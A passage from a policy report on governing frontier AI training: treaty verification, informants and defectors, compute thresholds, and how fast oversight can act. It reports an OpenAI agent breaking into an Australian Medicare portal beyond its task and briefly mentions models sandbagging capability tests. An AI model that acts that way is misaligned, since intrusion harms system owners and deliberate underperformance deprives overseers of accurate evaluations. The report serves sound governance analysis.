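| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Perhaps with great difficulty |

The treaty text allows 120 days for all covered clusters, but the timetable conflicts with this by allowing two years for the smallest. The larger gap is that a hidden cluster of around 1,000 chips could break the ban in 12 days, although it would need about eight months to match GPT-4's total training compute.

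If a country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it.

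A refusal would still arouse suspicion, and the draft lets countries respond to credible evidence of a violation without the council's consent. They should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but could sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort. The quality of the evidence is therefore critical, because a mistaken report could contribute to a military attack.

### When the limits would end

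The treaty would have no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have solved problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, over a period of years
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
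- a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to develop the technology.

The accompanying paper suggests these, but they are not terms of the treaty, which sets no test for meeting them. The council could raise the thresholds by consensus, and a conference every three years would review how the treaty was working. In the 1970s, NIH could relax its DNA rules as permitted experiments produced more evidence. Under this treaty, alignment researchers could study existing and smaller models, but they would have little direct evidence about larger ones until someone took the risk of training one.

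A country could leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and could still face attack if it later resumed banned work. A country determined to leave would probably refuse to give up or disable this hardware, much as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

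### Chips in exchange for regulation

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed a less drastic arrangement in 2025. Countries would regulate frontier training at home, for example through risk assessments and advance approval of runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor and certify these national systems. A separate agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

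Belfield's plan would let frontier training continue, possibly in a joint project between the United States and its allies. It could also build on existing measures, such as export controls and the EU's notification rules. A government that wanted chips would have a reason to pass a law even if it doubted that superintelligence was dangerous. Scher and colleagues also use chips as an incentive, since countries that stayed outside their treaty would normally be refused them.

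The incentive is strong for a country that must import its chips but much weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China has begun to make its own. Smuggling weakens the incentive further. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Certification also mainly shows that a government can supervise its companies, and is weaker evidence about whether the government is running a secret project itself.

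### Where informants fit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten ways to check compliance and groups them partly by whether the suspected country must grant access. Satellites can photograph a data centre without the country's permission, but inspectors need it to enter. Informants can be useful with or without permission. A defector doesn't need it, but a formal programme that lets employees meet foreign officials in private does.

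Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret. The paper proposes six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the chips record what they compute.
2. Devices on the cables between chips sample the data passing through.
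3. Sensors measure electricity use and other signals, while separate trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for contradictions.
6. National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

The first three need further research or new equipment, and a determined government could probably get round them today. The last three could start much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

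Informants can also expose attempts to defeat the other layers. To fool the sensors, a government would need engineers to tamper with them and researchers to invent a plausible false workload. To hide a data centre, it would need builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants, any of whom could report it.

Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblowing programme could work under heavy surveillance. The developer would regularly send relevant staff, including people with nothing to report, to a nearby building secured by the foreign inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the developer could not identify whistleblowers by how long they stayed. Employees could check their employer's declarations on a supervised computer. Someone who knew of no secret run might still notice that a declaration gave the wrong number of chips for their own project.

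The number of people involved makes a large difference. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a chance q of reporting it,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting, a project of 300 people would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one report, while a group of 20 would have only an 18 percent chance. Large AI projects have usually involved hundreds of people, but a government could choose a small, loyal team, and teams may shrink as AI does more of the research. The calculation also depends on people deciding independently, and there are historical reasons to doubt that they would.

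### Vanunu and the Soviet defectors

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly took photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times, which published his account in October 1986. Experts the newspaper consulted concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than outsiders had generally assumed. American intelligence had believed since around the late 1960s that Israel could make such weapons, so Vanunu mainly revealed the scale of the programme.

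Before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his evidence did not show a breach or give inspectors a right to enter, and Israel kept its weapons. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty with countries that refused to join.

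The Soviet case is a closer test because the government was violating a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, but soon began a huge secret weapons programme that used civilian institutes as cover. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the true cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

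Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, was the first senior insider to expose it. He defected to Britain in 1989 while on a trip to Paris. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow for access. Their experts visited several sites in 1991, but Soviet staff concealed evidence. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it in more detail. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

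The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each had even a 1 in 1,000 independent chance of informing foreign governments, a report would have been practically certain, yet a senior insider took about 15 years to come forward. They all faced the same secret police and travel restrictions, and many knew only their own part of the work. Alibek later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. AI engineers who think a rival country is cheating could excuse their own government's violation in the same way.

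Soviet scientists had no confidential channel to inspectors and no promise of asylum, so a system that offered both might have brought a report sooner. Pasechnik escaped during a foreign trip, which supports giving scientists regular contact with outsiders. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the treaty's limit in little more than a day, so informants would be much more likely to reveal a programme that lasted for years than to stop its first run. Even late reports can be valuable, as when Pasechnik and Alibek told foreign experts where to look.

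### Objections and replies

The treaty draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with any relatives and close associates at risk. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or threaten them, and would have to provide anonymous reporting channels. One objection is that an authoritarian government willing to hide a training run would also be willing to break this promise. The draft makes mistreating whistleblowers a separate violation, but the council would need consensus to punish it, so China or the United States could veto a penalty against itself.

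Asylum is meant to protect informants when their own government will not. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 US law that let up to 100 defectors a year settle in the country with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to informants. But a visa helps only someone who can leave, and their government may punish relatives who stay behind. The draft treaty would offer families asylum and safe travel, though the travel would probably require either help from the government they were fleeing or a secret escape.

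False accusations are another danger. An employee might invent a violation to get asylum or money, and a government might use a false informant to justify inspecting a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after independent confirmation. Scher and colleagues leave rewards optional, partly because governments may see them as payments for betraying one's country. The yearly limit on inspections would restrict the damage false reports could do, but a government could use up the limit by provoking searches of innocent sites.

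Governments will also object that informants could reveal military secrets. Baker and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to find evidence, but could not hand over a model or its code. Staff could tell their employer if inspectors asked for more than that. Countries would still have to change their secrecy laws, because the treaty forbids them to prosecute a protected informant. That would be a major concession, since even the broad American proposal to protect whistleblowers who go public excludes classified information.

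The treaty could also give governments more power over their citizens. Governments would track where some AI researchers work, and American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race would be a greater threat to freedom because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. The strength of that reply depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues also propose narrow powers, joint control and public information to limit abuse, but these safeguards would be hard to enforce in a country without independent courts.

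### The talks between the United States and China

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington says "Super Intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

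In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Such incidents already cross borders. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement of this kind, although the FRONTIER Act would create one for frontier developers.

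The next round of talks was due in November. Around 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). In early December, it was unclear whether the November round had taken place.

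Neither government has announced talks on limiting training, registering chips or protecting informants. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages. The incident channel resembles one measure in the second stage, which also includes advance notice of major training runs. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He said China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

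## Whether compute thresholds still find the runs that matter

Most of the laws and bills described so far, and the draft treaty, use training compute to decide which runs or models they cover. Regulators settled on this measure in 2023 and 2024, when the most capable models were usually those trained with the most FLOP. Since then, developers have learned to get more capability from each FLOP, and to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP still catches the largest runs, but some of the strongest models of 2026 appear to fall below it.

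### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on the grounds that more training compute generally means lower prediction error, which generally means greater abilities, which generally mean greater risk. Because each of these correlations is loose, Heim and Koessler want a threshold used only as a first filter. They compare it to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks.

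Compute is known before training and is easy to calculate. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. A test score is easier to manipulate, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability it measures. A run with ten times the compute also costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

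Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first.

### The case against

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere. She pointed out that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The number still looks arbitrary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares treaty proposals, and the four that would ban runs above a certain size set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

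Hooker also showed that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because a small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a large one. But Hooker attributed much of the progress to better data and training methods, which reduce the compute a developer needs.

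A third complaint concerns how training compute is counted. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists cases that a definition has to settle. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does training ever end? If a very large model discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a smaller model, does the smaller model take on the larger one's regulatory status? States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one and not in another.

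Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that a threshold can be useful without measuring risk precisely, as long as it is only used to start an inquiry. Their reply addresses the complaint that some large models are harmless, but not the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, which don't trigger an inquiry.

### How fast efficiency erodes a threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Ho and colleagues (2024, cited in Heim and Koessler) estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months, which means efficiency nearly tripled each year.

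Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency then improves threefold a year. Three years later, the same ability needs

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

On the example cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the run would take about 26 hours instead of 29 days. At the rental prices Infobae assumed, its cost would fall from $175–245 million to about $6.5–9 million. The model would be well below both the American and European thresholds. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

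| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| Ninefold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1 year |

Gains of twofold and fivefold a year are close to the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, in which the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The gain would be ninefold if AI systems doubled the speed of research, so that each threefold gain took six months. This case is worth considering because METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, although METR did not measure efficiency alone.

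After three years, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 90. The true uncertainty is larger, because these rates describe text prediction and may not hold for abilities such as hacking. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of efficiency and no agreement on which kind of performance to measure.

They also describe a dilemma for regulators. If the threshold falls as efficiency improves, it keeps covering the same abilities but brings in more and more small developers. If it rises, it covers fewer developers, but officials accept more risk. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency improves if society gets better at defending itself, for example by using AI to strengthen cybersecurity.

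The right compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. A regulator can keep or raise the threshold to find the most advanced models each year, but has to lower it to find every model that could help someone make a weapon. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as having the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But California's definition of catastrophic risk describes harms that an older or smaller model might also cause.

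### Reinforcement learning and inference

Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after pre-training to remain modest, and doubted that they could make a model as capable as one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in those subjects. Epoch AI thinks these small models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so even the EU's threshold would miss them.

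By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the stages after pre-training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from about 1 percent before o1. The EU and the three American states count compute from every stage toward their thresholds, so more reinforcement learning raises the total.

*Beyond Training* (2026) examined existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on inference compute, the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it. Yet a reasoning model often does better on a hard task when given more time to reason, and its owner can run many copies together. The model behind the Hugging Face attack would have had the same training compute if OpenAI had run one agent instead of hundreds.

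*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining the two kinds of compute in one measure:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how much training and inference compute each count. If the weights are equal, a model trained with a tenth of the compute but using ten times as much inference gets the same score. This measure would be more realistic, but an authority could not calculate it before a training run, because users decide much later how long the model will work on a task. The paper calls the formula imperfect.

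Developers still carry out very large training runs. After GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, some observers concluded that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* disputed this. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took several times 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26.

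If so, the 10^26 FLOP threshold separates models of similar ability. Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law if it has begun even one run above the threshold. But the law's transparency and incident reports concern frontier models, so they would not cover most of the Claude models released that year.

### How many models cross the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26. Another 22 models probably fell short of 10^25, but Epoch could not rule them out. It gave only nine of the 33 estimates its highest grade for precision.

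Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 expected these numbers to rise quickly:

| Forecast | Threshold | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | About 30 by the start of 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | More than 200 by the start of 2030 |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run. Its projected count for early 2027 ranges from about 10 models if investment stalls to 80 in a boom. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

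No comparable count for late 2026 appears to exist, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasts are accurate so far. Kaplan's statement suggests that the forecasts for the 10^26 threshold may be too high, because one of the largest developers produced several leading models without crossing it.

The growth is already a practical problem for the EU's threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by early December. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right, the AI Office's present staff of about 125 would be too small to assign one full-time official to each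 model.

The number of companies may grow more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and several models from one company can share a safety framework and a security team. An authority that supervises companies would therefore have a shorter list than one that supervises models.

### Open models and distributed training

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. The gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A particular dangerous ability could take more or less than four months to reach open models.

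A compute threshold can alert officials to the original training run, but it does little to catch fine-tuning once the parameters are public. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Llama 3.1-405B, 1 percent is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100 chips could perform in 11 days. The thresholds now in force do not require notice of a run that small, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover much routine commercial work. The best time to examine an open model is therefore before its release.

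Distributed training, in which one run uses chips in several places, causes a different problem. Training this way is harder than training at a single site because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the parameters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer of these exchanges, so it suits distributed training better than pre-training does.

A developer has the same duty to report a run when the chips are spread out, because the law counts the run's total compute. Spreading them out mainly makes the report harder to confirm, since a satellite image or one cloud company's records may show only part of the work. The 2024 US draft rule partly accounted for this by including clusters spread over several sites.

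### Other ways to choose which runs to oversee

Each alternative to a fixed threshold would miss different runs and depend on different people for information.

| Trigger | Runs it catches | Runs it misses | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Smaller runs that reproduce earlier frontier abilities | Runs still below it, including most fine-tuning | The developer, before the run |
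| Threshold tied to the largest run | Runs close to the largest in compute | Efficient runs that produce strong models with less compute | All large developers, because the threshold depends on their figures |
| Company revenue or research spending | Every run by a large developer, including small and internal ones | Dangerous runs by small companies | The company's accounts |
| Capability tests | Runs whose models show a dangerous ability, whatever their size | Runs that nobody tests and abilities that the tests do not reveal | The developer or outside testers, once there is a model to test |
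| Reports from cloud companies and data centres | Large runs on rented chips, including undeclared ones | Runs on a developer's own chips, unless owners must report too | The company that operates the chips |

#### Lower or adjustable thresholds

Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, and developers can still estimate a run's total compute before training. If officials followed the threefold example exactly, they would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. A run at that level costs less than $10 million, so the duties would have to be light enough for small companies, perhaps a one-page notice rather than an annual audit.

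Others would move the threshold up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out Haydn Belfield's plan to trade chips for regulation, in which the threshold is expected to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures. Kumar and Manning tested a similar idea, a threshold at one tenth of the largest run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

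A moving threshold would help a small agency by keeping its workload steady, but it makes the law harder to follow. With Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest run, the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If a rival secretly completed a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and other developers could not know this unless an authority collected the figures and announced the result. Models between the old and new thresholds would also lose their special status without becoming any safer.

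An authority could avoid most of this by setting the threshold for a year at a time. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to make it possible to replace the measure itself as well as the number. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from early 2026 gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Designation is the EU's main way to apply its systemic-risk rules to a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

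#### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their sample text, the law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Unlike California's revenue test for large developers, this spending test would cover a heavily funded company that had no sales yet. The law would also cover dangers unrelated to a particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

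Spending is easier for lawmakers to follow than training techniques, and outsiders can compare it with a company's claims. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for example, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one. Deciding which spending counts as AI research could be harder at a company like Google, which has many other businesses.

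The main weakness, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the limit. In the threefold example, a run costing less than $10 million reproduces the dangerous ability after three years. That is less than 1 percent of the spending that would bring a company under the law.

A spending trigger also identifies which companies to oversee, but not when they train. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers could report regularly and also disclose major decisions that are likely to make a model much more capable, such as using a new form of training. For regulators to oversee runs, the law would need to require developers to disclose these decisions before training starts.

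A mixed trigger would fix the problem with the Claude models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that applies to any developer with at least one model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or at a computing cost of $100 million, and then covers all of that developer's risky activities. One large run would therefore bring the developer's smaller models under the law too.

#### Capability tests

Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Testers can find a dangerous ability in a small model that every compute threshold would miss.

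Tests of a model's abilities cannot identify a run before it starts. Testers may also miss an ability that a user later discovers, and a model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Tests therefore work better when another trigger, such as compute or spending, has already made them compulsory.

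A related proposal would count a model's users. The European Commission's research centre studied this criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). User numbers indicate how many people a failure could affect, but they are zero during training and stay low for a model that a company uses only internally.

#### Reports from cloud companies and data centres

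All of these triggers except outside testing depend largely on the developer's own figures. A company that rents out chips can supply a second set of figures. California's SB 1047 was vetoed in 2024, and the rule on foreign cloud customers that the Commerce Department proposed that year does not appear to have taken effect.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that SB 1047 required checks only on customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. If the threshold for models is too high, the threshold for customers will be too.

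Lowering the threshold would greatly increase the number of customers to check. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days takes 100,000 H100s, which few customers can rent, while a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 3,700. Even 100,000 is less than 1 percent of the AI chips in use at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s. Most customers use their chips for something other than frontier training, and a record of chip-hours alone does not show which customers are training a model.

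The reports would also be less independent for some of the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity. When either company trains a model on its own chips, it would be both the developer and the data centre operator, so an inspector or an embedded evaluator would have to check the reported figures on site.

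## How the cases cope with speed and commercial ownership

Oversight is harder because a training run can finish within weeks and the company that pays for it holds nearly all the information about it. The table compares how the arrangements described so far deal with these two problems.

| Case | Trigger | Stage | Who supplies the information | How fast the authority can act | Who can stop a run |
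|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA rules, 1976 | Grant application | Before the work | Researchers and universities | Before the work starts | NIH, by withholding money |
| US draft reporting rule, 2024 (never in force) | 10^26 operations or a large cluster | Up to six months before a run | Developer | Quarterly notices, no power to act | Company only |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | From two weeks after the developer knows the total | Developer, whistleblowers, scientific panel | No fixed time | Company; the Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
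| China's filing rules | Public service that could influence opinion | Before public release | Provider, then official tests | Before release | Company; the regulator can refuse release |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the main duties | Internal use, release and incidents | Developer, staff, the public | After a report, due in 72 hours or 15 days | Company only |
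| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Reasonable belief in a danger or breach | Any | Employees and contractors | Depends on who receives the report | Company only |
| Company pauses, 2026 | Alerts and staff decisions | During a run | The company's own monitoring | About an hour under OpenAI's procedure | Company only |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Any | Developer, verification organisations | At once in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce |
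| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Any | Developer, auditors | After a court decision | Federal judge |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | Before release | Developer, federal testers | Before release | Company only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Advanced model | Before a run | Developer, inspectors | Before the run starts | New federal department |
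| Draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for a ban | Before and during a run | Developer, inspectors, informants | Before the run starts | Inspectors and a technical body |

Every American official or judge in the table who could stop an AI run would get that power from a bill or a draft. In early December 2026, only the developers had a procedure ready for stopping one.

### Deadlines and the pace of development

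The example cluster of 100,000 H100 chips takes about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. It could complete three such runs between quarterly summaries of internal use, 12 between annual audits in Illinois, and 25 before a developer had to renew its entry in New York's register.

Long intervals between checks do little harm when the information changes slowly, as a company's ownership usually does. But officials get no warning from an annual audit about a model that the developer trains and deploys between audits.

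The leading model can change within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and less than three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the best model then available. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released another model by 9 November. An agency that needed three months to assess a model would often finish after the model's successor was on sale.

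Companies seldom disclose how long they use a model internally before release. GPT-6.1 Astra existed by 28 September, and OpenAI was still holding it back from release on 18 November, 51 days later. Anthropic has proposed a compulsory wait before internal use, which would give officials time to test a model before it helped to build the next one.

Anthropic warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An agency that waits for the developer's evaluation would act even later.

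### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent got into the portal, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

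| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
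| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, when no reporting deadline would normally have started. Its security team found the incident while looking back through billions of agent runs from training and evaluation. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Australia would still have learned of the breach 57 days late, long enough for the example cluster to complete almost two training runs.

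The American state laws would probably not have required a report even if all of them had been in force, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act might have covered the breach as a loss of control. OpenAI would then have had to tell the US Commerce Department, but not the Australian government.

The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay, but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. A designated contact who forwarded such warnings immediately could have saved, at little cost, much of the nine days the email took to reach the Prime Minister's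 office. Detecting the breach sooner would have required better monitoring at OpenAI or at the portal.

### Trade secrets and shares

Developers keep their methods secret from competitors, and even Anthropic's share offering documents omit much of what an authority would want to know. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that the company does not disclose how it decides to divide its computing capacity between training, research and customers. An authority could therefore learn from the documents that Anthropic spends heavily on new models, but not when it trains them.

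Staff also have a financial interest in their employer's success. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. They have to keep most of the rest for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose an engineer with $2 million in shares sells a tenth on the first day. If news of a dangerous run then cut the share price by 20 percent, the engineer would lose $360,000 on the rest. A confidential report to an official may not affect the price, so the conflict of interest is greatest when a warning is likely to become public or lead to a halt.

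A public listing can also make staff more independent, because employees can sell the shares they have earned. The company then has less opportunity to threaten that equity later, as OpenAI did in its old exit agreements.

### Investors and computing contracts

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to 30 September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier estimate of $518 billion, about 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of how much capacity it used.

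Many of the company's customers, by contrast, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. A long pause in training could therefore drive away customers as well as leave chips idle.

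A commentary in Common Dreams argues that such contracts and the need to satisfy public shareholders together create a powerful incentive against any pause. It adds that once pension funds own the shares, millions of households will have a stake in opposing a slowdown. The commentary called for Congress to halt share offerings by frontier developers until it had set up a licensing system, but Anthropic listed its shares without such a system in place.

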